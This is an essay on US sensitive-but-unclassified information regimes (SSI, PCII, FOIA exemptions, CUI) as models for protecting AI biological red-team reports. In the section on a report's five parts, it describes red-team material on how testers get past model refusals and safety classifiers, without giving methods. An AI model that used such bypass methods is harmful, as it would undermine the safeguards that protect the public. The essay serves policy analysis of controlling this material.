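# Protecting hazardous information without classifying it: US sensitive-but-unclassified categories as precedents for AI biosecurity reports

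## What these categories are and what an AI biological red-team report contains

Sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information is information the United States government holds and restricts without classifying it. Examples include airport screening procedures, weak points in privately owned infrastructure and the defences of chemical plants. No single law governs it. Congress and the agencies built separate regimes for different subjects, and four are the main precedents: Sensitive Security Information (SSI) for transport, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) for material that companies hand over voluntarily, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) for high-risk chemical sites, and Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the government-wide system dating from 2010.

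AI biological red-team reports are a newer kind of document that raises the same problem. In them, developers of large AI models and outside evaluators describe their tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm and how well the model's safeguards hold. The name comes from the military practice of having a "red team" play the enemy. Much of the testing tries to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model's help than without it. Some of these reports now reach federal agencies, which then hold records that may be dangerous, commercially valuable, embarrassing, or none of these, depending on the page.

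### The gap between a secret and an open record

Classification is the government's strongest form of protection. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified information as information that an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act requires agencies to mark as classified and protect. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees both classification and CUI. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes the three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

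To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a specific duty that requires the information, and an organisation needs approved rooms and computer systems to hold it. Few of the people who build AI models, test them or repair their safeguards work under those conditions. Classification also requires an official with the authority to classify and a written guide that others use to determine which facts in a subject are secret and at what level. These guides are hard to write well. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine of them from the State Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Commerce Department, and found eight deficient in some required element. The Commerce Department is the parent of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

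An ordinary agency record has almost no protection by comparison. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request it, and the agency must release it unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. For about thirty years, courts let agencies use Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, as something close to a catch-all for unclassified records that could help someone break the law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a dispute over maps and data on explosives stored at a naval base. *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, guidance from the Justice Department's Office of Information Policy, directed agencies to possible alternatives for sensitive records that the exemption no longer covered. Danger alone is therefore a much weaker basis for withholding a record than it was before 2011. Exemptions 3 and 4 matter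 most for a document that comes from a company.

### Exemption 3: secrecy by statute

Exemption 3 brings the secrecy provisions of other federal statutes into FOIA. Under the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, a statute qualifies if it leaves the agency no discretion to release the material, or if it sets particular criteria for withholding or names particular types of matter to withhold. In either case, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears much FOIA litigation, looks for the purpose of secrecy in the statute's own words or in FOIA's legislative history, and does not accept an agency's interpretation of a vaguer statute as a substitute.

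Under a rule Congress added in 2009, any statute enacted after 28 October of that year must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it. In 2015 a federal court refused to let an agency rely on a 2014 information-security statute because it lacked the citation. Executive orders do not normally qualify. The D.C. and Eleventh Circuits have accepted one, but that order used a power Congress had granted to continue Congress's own confidentiality provision for export licences.

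In Exemption 3 cases, courts generally ask only whether the statute qualifies as a withholding statute and whether the record falls within it. Because they do not usually weigh how dangerous the particular record is, Exemption 3 is the most secure basis for withholding unclassified material. It is also the hardest to obtain, since it requires an act of Congress.

### Exemption 4 and the meaning of "confidential"

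Exemption 4 requires no new statute. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the government obtained from a "person", which includes companies. For most of FOIA's history, the hard part was deciding what counted as "confidential". Under *National Parks*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision, an agency had to show that release would impair the government's ability to get such information in future or cause the submitter substantial competitive harm. In 1992 the same court relaxed the rule for voluntary submissions, protecting those that the submitter did not customarily publish.

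The Supreme Court discarded the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on the stores that accept food stamps, including how much each store redeemed. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, the district court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release them. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

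Writing for six justices, Neil Gorsuch gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of private or secret. The Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), quotes the holding that information qualifies at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The owner must always have kept the information private, but the Court left open whether the government's assurance is also necessary, because the grocers in the case had received one.

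Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would have kept a milder harm requirement, under which information could be withheld only if its release would do genuine damage to the owner's economic or business interests. He objected that the majority's rule closes off records "whenever government and business wish it so". The same objection applies to AI reports, because a developer and an agency may both want to withhold a report for reasons that have little to do with biology.

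Agencies now work from the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, which advises them to consider both conditions. An assurance can be express, in a letter, website notice or regulation, or implied by how the agency has treated similar records. The claim fails if the agency announces in advance that it will publish the submission. The department's guide to Exemption 4, which covers case law mainly to the end of 2022, lists the evidence courts have considered about how the owner handles the information: restricted internal access, markings, confidentiality agreements, and whether the information is already public. Courts want this evidence to be sworn and specific, and have rejected unsworn company letters as hearsay.

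Part of the harm test has since returned, because FOIA now also requires an agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The Second Circuit and the federal district court in Washington, D.C., take this to mean harm to the submitter's commercial interests, and the D.C. court also counts the risk that other companies will stop submitting information. A court in California has held that the loss of privacy is sufficient harm.

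Two other words in the exemption, one of which is "commercial", are likely to cause more trouble for a red-team report than "confidential". The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough. A lower court has held that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. The D.C. Circuit also refused long ago to treat a non-commercial scientist's research design as commercial, which makes the exemption harder to claim for a university laboratory that designs biological tests of AI models. Developers have a more encouraging precedent from nuclear power, where the D.C. Circuit accepted a non-profit industry institute's safety reports as commercial because disclosure could materially affect the fortunes of its member utilities.

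The other difficulty is the requirement that information be "obtained from a person", which excludes information the government generates itself. In a 1969 case, the Veterans Administration had tested hearing aids with its own staff and equipment, and the court held that only the hearing aids, not the test data, had come from outside the government. A government-run evaluation of an AI model is much like those tests. But in 2004 the Ninth Circuit protected inspectors' observations of a company's raisins, and other later decisions have protected government analysis that relies heavily on a company's data. Whether the exemption covers a CAISI test would probably depend on how much of the record came from the developer.

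The Trade Secrets Act backs Exemption 4 by making it a crime for officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as covering at least everything the exemption covered, so an agency that could withhold a company's information generally had to. *Argus Leader* widened the exemption, and it is unsettled whether the Act still covers everything the exemption does. Protection under either one does not depend on whether disclosure would endanger the public, so the same test applies to a recipe for a weapon as to a price list.

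### A marking is not a statute

A marking is an instruction to the people who hold a document about how to store it, how to send it, and whom to show it to. A withholding statute gives the agency a legal ground to refuse a public request for the document. A marking does not itself provide that ground, but the two often appear together and are easily confused.

Under the CUI regulation in the eCFR, when a law requires or permits disclosure, the agency must decide by that law's criteria and not by the record's status as CUI. Slides from the National Archives (2018) say that a marking alone does not exempt anything and that each request needs its own determination. This is partly because, as the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* training page explains, staff cannot properly carry out a FOIA analysis when they create a document, since the content needs analysis at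 the time of the request. Most FOIA exemptions are also discretionary, so an agency cannot use FOIA itself as the authority for a new category of protected information.

An agency can mark a biological test report as controlled and restrict staff access to it, but if someone requests the report and no exemption covers its contents, the agency has to release it. The agency can withhold an unmarked page if a withholding statute covers it.

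### The five parts of a report

Whether a page needs protection depends on what it contains. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center that has not been peer reviewed, offers a usable standard. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It focuses mainly on information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to create a significant and broad threat. Reviewers score probability and impact on five-point scales. A high-risk project may continue while its sensitive methods or data stay unpublished. The framework was written for biosecurity research in general, but withholding some contents and publishing the rest also suits an AI report, which has five separable parts.

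The conclusion, which may be a single sentence, states whether the model crossed a danger threshold, usually one the developer set beforehand. It gives an attacker little beyond the name of a model worth trying, and it is the part the public and legislators have the most reason to want. A developer may still want to hide it, because a bad result can delay a product or embarrass the company.

Methods and scores describe who or what the testers examined, on which tasks, and with what results. Most of this information is commercially sensitive because a rival could learn how the developer tests and where its model is weak. More detailed results are more hazardous. An average score is harmless, but a breakdown showing which step of a dangerous procedure the model helps with most is closer to advice.

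Test questions and reference answers on a hazardous subject are themselves hazardous, because experts write the questions to capture the difficult parts of the work and the answers explain how to overcome them. Questions without answers reveal less, but they still show what specialists regard as the obstacles. Another reason to withhold a test is that developers may train on it once it is public, deliberately or not, which would make its scores much less meaningful.

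Transcripts of conversations with the model vary more in how hazardous they are than any other part of the report. A transcript full of refusals contains little hazardous information, but if the model complied, the transcript includes its answers, which may be right or wrong. Only someone with the relevant expertise can tell which, and there may be a lot to read.

A report's material on safeguard weaknesses describes how testers got past a model's refusals or its classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers). This material may contain no biology, but it is hazardous because, while a weakness lasts, readers could use the same methods to get everything that the safeguards hold back. It is also the part of the report that a developer would least want to appear in the press or in a lawsuit.

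The hazardous information is therefore mainly in the questions and answers, the transcripts of successful attempts, and the unrepaired weaknesses. Exemption 4 may well cover these when a company owns them and keeps them confidential, but only as business information. Test questions from a non-commercial laboratory could be just as dangerous and have a weaker claim to the exemption.

### A finding that did no harm in public

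One openly published study shows how much of such a report can be safe to release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus as the stand-in. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

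Four of the 77 participants with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold effect from AI help on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest handicap to a sizeable benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it applies to models from mid-2025.

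The paper publishes its conclusion, design, scoring criteria and step-by-step results. Before publication, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Reviewing the trial's transcripts would take a lot of work. Participants with AI access averaged 23 prompts a day, and the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, so a reviewer would have to separate dangerous text from text that only looks dangerous. A rule that sealed every page of every biological test would also have sealed this paper, which contains some of the best public evidence on uplift.

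### The questions for comparing the regimes

SSI, PCII, CVI and CUI were created to address different problems, and their rules do not correspond exactly. They can be compared by asking seven questions, each of which matters in practice for an AI report.

- Who decides what the regime protects? The developer knows its own report best and has the strongest motive to over-claim; an agency official may lack the biology.
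- Whom do the rules bind? Some regimes bind "covered persons", private parties included. Rules that bind only federal staff do nothing about a contractor or an outside evaluator with a copy.
- Who may see the information? A need-to-know rule without a clearance requirement could admit the engineers who have to repair a safeguard, but someone still has to judge the need.
- Can the agency withhold it from the public? The answer depends on whether the regime has a statute that satisfies Exemption 3, or has to rely on Exemption 4 or some other exemption record by record.
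- Can anyone use it against the submitter? A company that expects its candid account of a weakness to reappear in a lawsuit or an enforcement action will write a less candid account.
- What does a breach cost? Penalties range from workplace discipline to fines and prison, and a penalty that applies only to officials will not deter anyone else.
- When does protection end? A safeguard weakness may stop mattering once the developer has repaired it, while a correct answer to a dangerous laboratory question can stay dangerous for decades.

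## Sensitive Security Information: transport security since 1974

SSI is the oldest of the four regimes. It began in response to the airline hijackings of the early 1970s and now also covers ships, ports, railways and other surface transport. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs most of it. The Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation hold related powers.

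### From hijackings to ports and railways

According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), the White House put air marshals on flights and had passengers and their hand luggage screened in response to a 1970 hijacking that ended with the destruction of four airliners. Attacks continued, and Congress passed the Air Transportation Security Act in 1974. The Act let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbid the release of information that would endanger air travellers, even if FOIA would otherwise require it. The FAA's 1976 rules covered mostly operational secrets, such as hijacker profiles, baggage-screening protocols, airport and airline security programmes, and explosive detectors.

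The list grew after later attacks, including the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. In 1997 the FAA extended protection to anything its Administrator judged might reveal a systemic vulnerability in aviation, including details of inspections and alleged violations, and limited access to people with a need to know. The FAA argued that the whole security programme needs protection because sophisticated criminals collect apparently minor details to build a picture of it. This worry is reasonable, but the same argument could justify protecting any detail about the programme, however minor.

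Two months after the attacks of September 2001, Congress created TSA and gave it the power to designate SSI. The security test in the older statute was whether disclosure would harm the safety of air passengers. By the time of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the test was harm to the security of transportation, so the harm no longer had to involve passengers or aircraft. TSA's rule of May 2004 extended SSI to lists of critical transport assets that state and local governments had compiled. The rule, since much amended, was still in force in August 2026 as part 1520 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Sensitive Security Information*.

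### What counts as SSI

Section 114(r) of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the TSA Administrator to make rules against disclosing information obtained or developed in carrying out transport security, if the Administrator decides that disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy, reveal a trade secret or confidential business information, or harm the security of transportation. A company's confidential business information can therefore be SSI even if disclosing it would not harm transport security.

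TSA made most of these decisions in advance, by type of information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) lists 16 types, which fall roughly into these groups:

- security plans and programmes, security directives to the industry, and notices about threats;
- vulnerability assessments, threat information, lists of critical assets, details of inspections that could reveal a weakness, and the security of important government computer systems;
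- details of security measures, screening procedures, training materials, and the identities of air marshals and some other staff;
- specifications for detection equipment, descriptions of test objects and procedures, screeners' tests and their scores, and performance data from screening systems;
- the results of government-backed security research, trade secrets, and commercial information that its source does not customarily publish.

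A record of a listed type is SSI unless TSA provides otherwise in writing. No official has to examine it first, as one would before classifying a document. This makes the regime quick and cheap to run, but it also lets a document's author apply the rule broadly without consulting anyone. The remaining item on the list is open-ended and lets TSA designate any other information that meets the statutory test, on its own initiative or at another federal agency's request.

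Information about security tests is the part of SSI most like an AI red-team report. TSA tests its defences by trying to get prohibited objects past them. SSI covers the method, the test object and the score, so an average failure rate gets the same protection as a description of how to defeat the scanner.

Protection has no general expiry date, but TSA or the Coast Guard can decide in writing that a record no longer qualifies. The rule sets a fixed period only for some details of TSA's own inspections. After 12 months, TSA releases the name of the airport and a description of the violation, but never the gate or other exact location.

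### Who must protect it

The SSI rule binds "covered persons", whom it defines mainly by their work. They include airlines, airport operators, cargo screeners, shipowners, port facilities, railways, companies that run airline reservation systems, DHS and the Department of Transportation. The rule also covers anyone who does transport-security research that either department funds or approves, and anyone who prepares a vulnerability assessment that will go to the government for a federal security programme. The duties extend to employees, contractors and grantees, and continue after they leave. Job applicants and trainees can also be covered.

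A covered person must take reasonable steps to safeguard SSI, show it only to other covered persons with a need to know, and pass outside requests for it to the government. Each page needs a marking at the top and a warning at the bottom. A covered person who receives an unmarked record must mark it and tell the sender to do the same, so SSI must be protected even when it is unmarked. Covered persons must also report leaks and destroy SSI once they no longer need it for security work.

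The definition of need to know is fairly broad. It includes people who carry out, supervise or train for approved security work, and lawyers or technical advisers who help a covered person comply. Government employees and contractors qualify if their duties require the information. TSA can, but need not, require a background check for access or restrict a particular document to named people. An airport can therefore give hundreds of screeners a new procedure without obtaining clearances for them.

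The penalties are milder than those for classified information. A breach can lead to a civil penalty, an order to retrieve the material or stop disclosing it, and, for federal employees, discipline up to dismissal. Disclosing SSI is not in itself a crime. Part 1520 also gives companies no immunity. It does not stop TSA from using an airline's own security records in an enforcement case against that airline, and one provision lets TSA show SSI to the accused party to help it prepare a defence.

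### Requests from the public and Congress

Section 114(r) applies "notwithstanding" FOIA, and DHS relies on it as a withholding statute under Exemption 3. ProPublica's *49 USC 114(s)*, a tally drawn from agencies' annual FOIA reports around 2008 and 2009, shows that DHS made 240 such claims under the section's earlier number. The section does not cite Exemption 3 because Congress enacted it before October 2009, when new withholding statutes were first required to do so. The Department of Transportation's parallel statute, the U.S. Code's *Sensitive security information*, does cite the exemption. When only part of a record is SSI, TSA may remove that part and release the rest.

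The statute does not authorize TSA to withhold SSI from a congressional committee entitled to the information. It also bars anyone from designating information as SSI to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security. The statute lists basic scientific research with no clear connection to transport security as an example of information that does not need this protection.

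Congress wrote limits of this kind into an appropriations Act that the President signed on 28 October 2009. The limits began in a bill about public access to maritime security plans. According to a U.S. Senate report on that bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost nothing, because agencies already followed the same standards. TSA's record over the previous few years is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

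### Inconsistent designation

Complaints about TSA began before the 2004 rule. In September 2004, two senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee objected that TSA had marked written answers to Congress as SSI even though it had not treated the same information as sensitive a month earlier. They asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to investigate.

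In 2005 GAO found that TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or on who could designate it. TSA did not track the documents it had marked and had no system for deciding when to lift a designation. A memo from TSA's Internal Security Policy Board described the identification of SSI as often "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *House Funders Critical of TSA, Handling of Sensitive Security Information* (2005) quotes the House Appropriations Committee as concluding that in essence every TSA employee could designate a document. The House committee proposed to withhold $10 million from DHS until the department had proper policies.

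The fullest account of what went wrong comes from the House Oversight investigation, which began with a dispute over slides. In July 2011, Representative Jason Chaffetz disclosed parts of a DHS presentation on airport security breaches, and a DHS lawyer accused him of releasing SSI unlawfully. The accusation was legally wrong because members of Congress are not covered persons. It prompted Andrew Colsky, a former director of TSA's SSI Office, to come forward. He thought the slides might not have qualified as SSI, since TSA had not marked them properly and they contained only cumulative figures and information that was already public.

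Career staff in the SSI Office advise on what qualifies as SSI, but the TSA Administrator, a political appointee, makes the final decision. Committee staff interviewed current and former members of the office and obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat issued joint findings that TSA had applied the designation inconsistently since 2004, had used it to keep some information from the public, and had repeatedly released other information against the SSI Office's advice.

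In 2009, several news organisations filed FOIA requests for a video of Chaffetz passing through an airport checkpoint. The SSI Office found no SSI in the video. The head of TSA's security operations disagreed, and TSA's chief counsel wrote that his arguments had persuaded her. Within the hour, she also asked how quickly the agency could mask the pat-down. TSA released the video with the pat-down obscured.

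Internal emails support Colsky's account of who overruled whom, but they do not establish a motive, because the committee did not recover the arguments that persuaded the chief counsel. Screening procedures are on the list of protected information, so a pat-down is at least arguably SSI, and Colsky conceded that the cameras' capabilities were worth considering. He also alleged more broadly that senior officials pressed staff to mark embarrassing documents about body scanners as SSI. He based this allegation partly on what colleagues had told him and partly on conversations he said he had overheard.

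TSA made the opposite mistake with the scanner images themselves. The SSI rule protects any image on a screening monitor, and SSI staff feared that terrorists could study published examples for weaknesses. In May 2008 TSA's public affairs office posted images on the agency's website anyway, to answer legitimate public concern about what the machines showed. TSA may release SSI if it first determines in writing that the release would not harm transport security, but the written explanation came well after the images were posted.

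Robert Metzler, the SSI Office's former deputy director, told the committee that his staff did not know what the decision meant for other images, including those in training material, in conference slides or from other machines, so they kept protecting all of them. DHS later withheld 2,000 scanner images from EPIC, which had requested them under FOIA. A requester could see some images on TSA's blog but be refused similar ones on security grounds.

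TSA was just as inconsistent about air marshals. The agency treated their presence on particular flights as SSI, yet its press office told reporters about marshals on board after newsworthy incidents. In one such case in 2008, Kip Hawley, then the Administrator, defended the release as good for security and within his authority, which it was. But the SSI Office learned of the release from the news, and Colsky complained that he could no longer vouch for the office's decisions in court because "I may find the very same information on the news the same day".

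TSA's arrangements made both failures likely. An official may face an inquiry for releasing something dangerous but often faces no consequences for withholding something harmless. Officials could bypass the SSI Office whether they wanted to publish information or conceal it, and nobody outside TSA had to approve either decision. Each unexplained exception made the remaining designations harder to defend, including the justified ones.

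### Corrections, and the Inspector General's objections

Congress had already tried to deal with old designations in an appropriations Act of 2006, which required DHS to release SSI more than three years old on request unless the Secretary determined in writing that it must stay protected. The government must therefore justify keeping a record protected, but only after someone asks for it, and the decision remains inside the department.

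The same section of the Act gave civil litigants a way to see SSI. Under part 1520, a lawyer representing a covered person, such as an airline, in a case about security requirements has a need to know, but an injured passenger suing the airline has no equivalent claim. The Act lets a party to a federal civil case see relevant SSI under a judge's protective order if the party has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. DHS can still refuse access based on a background check or the material's sensitivity.

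TSA also issued a directive on handling SSI in 2008 and a single handbook in 2012, with a standard form for revoking a designation, and introduced a system for reporting breaches. At the committee's hearing of May 2014, published as *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), Annmarie Lontz, who oversaw the SSI programme for TSA, testified that annual training had become compulsory for all employees and contractors. She said that staff aimed to redact as little as possible and considered how useful the information would be to an adversary, how detailed and how old it was, and whether it was already public. The committee accepted that TSA had made significant improvements but warned that political appointees could still easily circumvent the process.

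A dispute over an audit of John F. Kennedy International Airport soon tested the new arrangements. John Roth, the DHS Inspector General, whose office audits the department independently, sent TSA a draft in July 2014 and objected to the passages TSA wanted to remove. Government Executive (2015) reported his complaint that two successive heads of TSA had ignored his letters. According to *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*, by the independent watchdog group POGO, the head of the SSI programme replied instead and upheld the redactions.

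Roth thought the deleted passages were generic descriptions of weaknesses that would not help an attacker. DHS replied that it had to protect the passages because of current threat analysis and its experts' advice, and that it had given full weight to the public's right to know. Readers outside government could not judge who was right without seeing the text.

In September 2016, Roth gave TSA a draft summary of earlier audits of its airport computer systems. The agency redacted six items, and Roth objected again. MeriTalk reported that all six had appeared in earlier public reports by his office. One example from his objection, quoted by HSToday, was a description of warning lights on batteries in server rooms at Dallas/Fort Worth airport, which his office had published in 2014.

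Roth published the redacted version as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Summary Report on Audits of Security Controls for TSA Information Technology Systems at Airports* (2016), with a memo accusing TSA of "abusing its stewardship of the SSI program". He wrote that none of the redactions would make anyone safer. An attacker could have read the same facts in the earlier reports, and Lontz had said staff were to consider public availability, among other factors. Because the facts were already public, the redactions mainly made a critical summary harder to follow.

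The House Committee on Homeland Security requested a wider review from the same office in May 2016, and the results were less damning. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) found errors in how staff marked information for redaction and recommended updating the guides they used to identify SSI. HSToday put the error rate at 10 per cent and reported that the reviewers had found no unreasonable redactions. The review does not refute the 2016 examples, but it is evidence against treating them as typical of the SSI Office's work.

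It also found that the office settled most challenges to its redactions through informal discussion and did not consistently track them, so nobody knew how many there were. More than a decade earlier, in 2005, GAO had already found that TSA did not track its SSI documents.

### The air marshal and the limits of a regulation

The most important test of SSI's legal force involved a TSA air marshal, Robert MacLean. In July 2003 TSA briefed its marshals on a suspected al-Qaeda plot to hijack airliners. A few days later MacLean, who was based in Las Vegas, received a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. A supervisor told him the aim was to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and also illegal, because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights.

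He complained to the DHS Inspector General's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done, and then told a reporter for MSNBC. After the story appeared, several members of Congress objected, and TSA restored the missions within 24 hours. TSA identified him as the source only later, when colleagues recognised his voice in a television appearance and he admitted the earlier disclosure. The agency dismissed him in April 2006.

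The message had carried no SSI marking, and TSA designated it as SSI only about three years after sending it. The Oversight Committee's account implies that the designation came before MacLean's dismissal, while POGO dates it to four months after it. The late designation was awkward for TSA but did not settle the case, because the rule in force in 2003 already protected details of air-marshal deployments, whether or not they were marked. Before the Supreme Court, MacLean did not dispute that the regulations prohibited his disclosure.

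He relied instead on the federal whistleblower statute, which bars an agency from punishing an employee for disclosing what he reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law or a specific danger to public safety. The statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that an SSI regulation does not count as "law" for that purpose.

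Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress seemed to have chosen the word "law" deliberately, since it had used the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including once in the sentence that contains the exception. A separate exception covers secrecy ordered by the President, and Roberts thought it would be odd to require presidential action for that exception but let an agency create the other by regulation. He added that an agency with that power could avoid the statute by writing a rule against whistleblowing, although Congress had passed the statute because it did not trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers.

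The Court rejected the government's fallback argument that section 114(r) itself prohibited the disclosure. The section only directs TSA to make regulations and leaves it substantial discretion over what they forbid, so the Court held that the prohibition came from the regulations rather than the statute.

The Court did accept that the government's worry was legitimate. TSA had about 60,000 employees, and the security of its information might now depend on what each of them thought the public ought to know. Roberts wrote that Congress or the President would have to address this.

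The decision left the SSI rule in force and concerned only the punishment of federal employees. A private contractor who makes the same disclosure cannot rely on that whistleblower statute, which protects federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. TSA can also still refuse FOIA requests for SSI, because Congress directed it by statute to withhold the information "notwithstanding" FOIA. An agency that wants a secrecy rule to bind its own staff even when they report wrongdoing would need Congress to write the prohibition into law.

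### Two leaks without a whistleblower

Two large exposures of SSI were unintentional, and the information's status was not in dispute. In 2009 TSA posted its manual for managing airport screening on the government's website for contract opportunities. Black boxes covered the sensitive passages, but the text was still in the file, and readers could recover it by copying and pasting. The document was online for months before a blogger drew attention to it that December.

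The DHS Office of Inspector General investigated and distinguished a "visually redacted" document, in which boxes only cover the words, from one that is actually redacted. TSA had a specialist SSI office and staff authorized to handle the manual, and it had correctly identified what to conceal, but it published the file in the wrong form. A stricter need-to-know test or a heavier penalty for outsiders would not have prevented the disclosure.

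The other leak came from a private company. In January 2023 a Swiss hacker found a 2019 copy of the federal no-fly list, which names people barred from boarding aircraft, on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline based in Ohio. The file had about 1.5 million entries, many of them aliases or variant spellings, and the airline confirmed the exposure. Information used in passenger screening is on the list of protected types, and an airline is a covered person, so CommuteAir clearly had a duty to protect the file.

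The duty is much less specific about how to protect SSI. Part 1520 requires "reasonable steps", and its examples of secure storage are a locked desk, a filing cabinet and a locked room. It sets no technical standard for servers. It does require a company to destroy SSI that it no longer needs for security work. That rule may well have applied to a four-year-old copy of the list, but a company can follow it only if it keeps track of its copies.

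The hacker was not a covered person, because the rule applies to people based on their work or authorised access. TSA could pursue the airline for failing to protect the list, but part 1520 gave the agency no comparable power over someone who had simply found it.

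## Protected Critical Infrastructure Information: voluntary submissions since 2002

Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily tell the government where a power station, bank network or water system is weak. In return, the law limits what officials, litigants and the public can do with the information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme.

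### How the bargain came about

Private companies own much of the country's infrastructure, so the government depends on them to learn where that infrastructure is vulnerable. Companies had reasons to withhold this information, because a document describing a weakness could reach an attacker through a FOIA request, or end up with a plaintiff's lawyer or a regulator looking for violations.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the Act began as the President's proposal to exempt information about infrastructure vulnerabilities from FOIA. The Select Committee on Homeland Security extended the exemption to a broad new category of information and added some of the other protections that industry representatives wanted. Congress passed the expanded version in November 2002 as part of the Homeland Security Act.

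The Department of Homeland Security began taking submissions under an interim rule in February 2004 and issued the final rule, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, in September 2006. The rule is part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CISA republished it in the Federal Register in December 2022 with changes it described as non-substantive, so the programme still runs on essentially its 2006 terms.

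### What a company can submit

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or virtual, that are so vital to the United States that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Act defines critical infrastructure information as information that is "not customarily in the public domain" and relates to the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems. A protected system is any service, process or computer system that directly or indirectly affects whether an infrastructure facility can operate. The definition includes information about:

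- actual, potential or threatened attacks on infrastructure or interference with it, whether physical or by computer, that break the law, harm interstate commerce or threaten public health or safety;
- the ability of infrastructure to resist such attacks, including security tests, risk evaluations and estimates of vulnerability;
- operational problems and their solutions, such as repair, recovery and insurance, to the extent that they relate to such attacks.

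The reference to security tests comes closest to covering an AI red-team report, but it applies only to tests of infrastructure and the systems that infrastructure depends on.

The definition does not include a test of how much harm disclosure would do. TSA has to connect most SSI to some detriment to transport security, but a company submitting information to CISA needs to show only that the information concerns infrastructure security and is not customarily public. The rule also protects "business sensitive" material submitted with that information, even if the material is not commercial and its release would not cause substantial competitive harm. A company can therefore get protection for material that might fail the "commercial" test in Exemption 4.

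The submission must also be voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, a submission is voluntary if the agency receiving it has not used legal authority to compel it. Information can therefore qualify even if DHS could have demanded it. Applications for DHS security grants also count as voluntary, even though the applicant is seeking funding.

The Act does not protect information submitted to satisfy a regulatory requirement. It excludes information that a company submits during regulatory proceedings or that an agency relies on in licensing and permitting decisions, and for securities lawsuits it also excludes certain financial filings. DHS's rule limits the regulatory exclusion to information previously submitted to DHS. A company required to give the same information to another agency might therefore be able to give DHS a protected copy, but under the Act it must still submit the information to the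 other agency, and the Act does not protect that agency's copy.

### From submission to validation

Suppose an electricity company has tested its control systems and wants to share the results with CISA. CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection* explains that the company must attach two statements. In the express statement, the company says it is volunteering the information and expects protection under the Act. In the certification statement, a named person with authority to submit the information gives contact details and certifies that the information is not customarily public.

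The company can send the package through an online portal or by post. It can also submit information by telephone if it follows up in writing within 15 days. Federal employees outside the programme office can receive submissions only if the programme's manager has designated them. The Act does not protect test results that the company simply emails to a regulator it knows.

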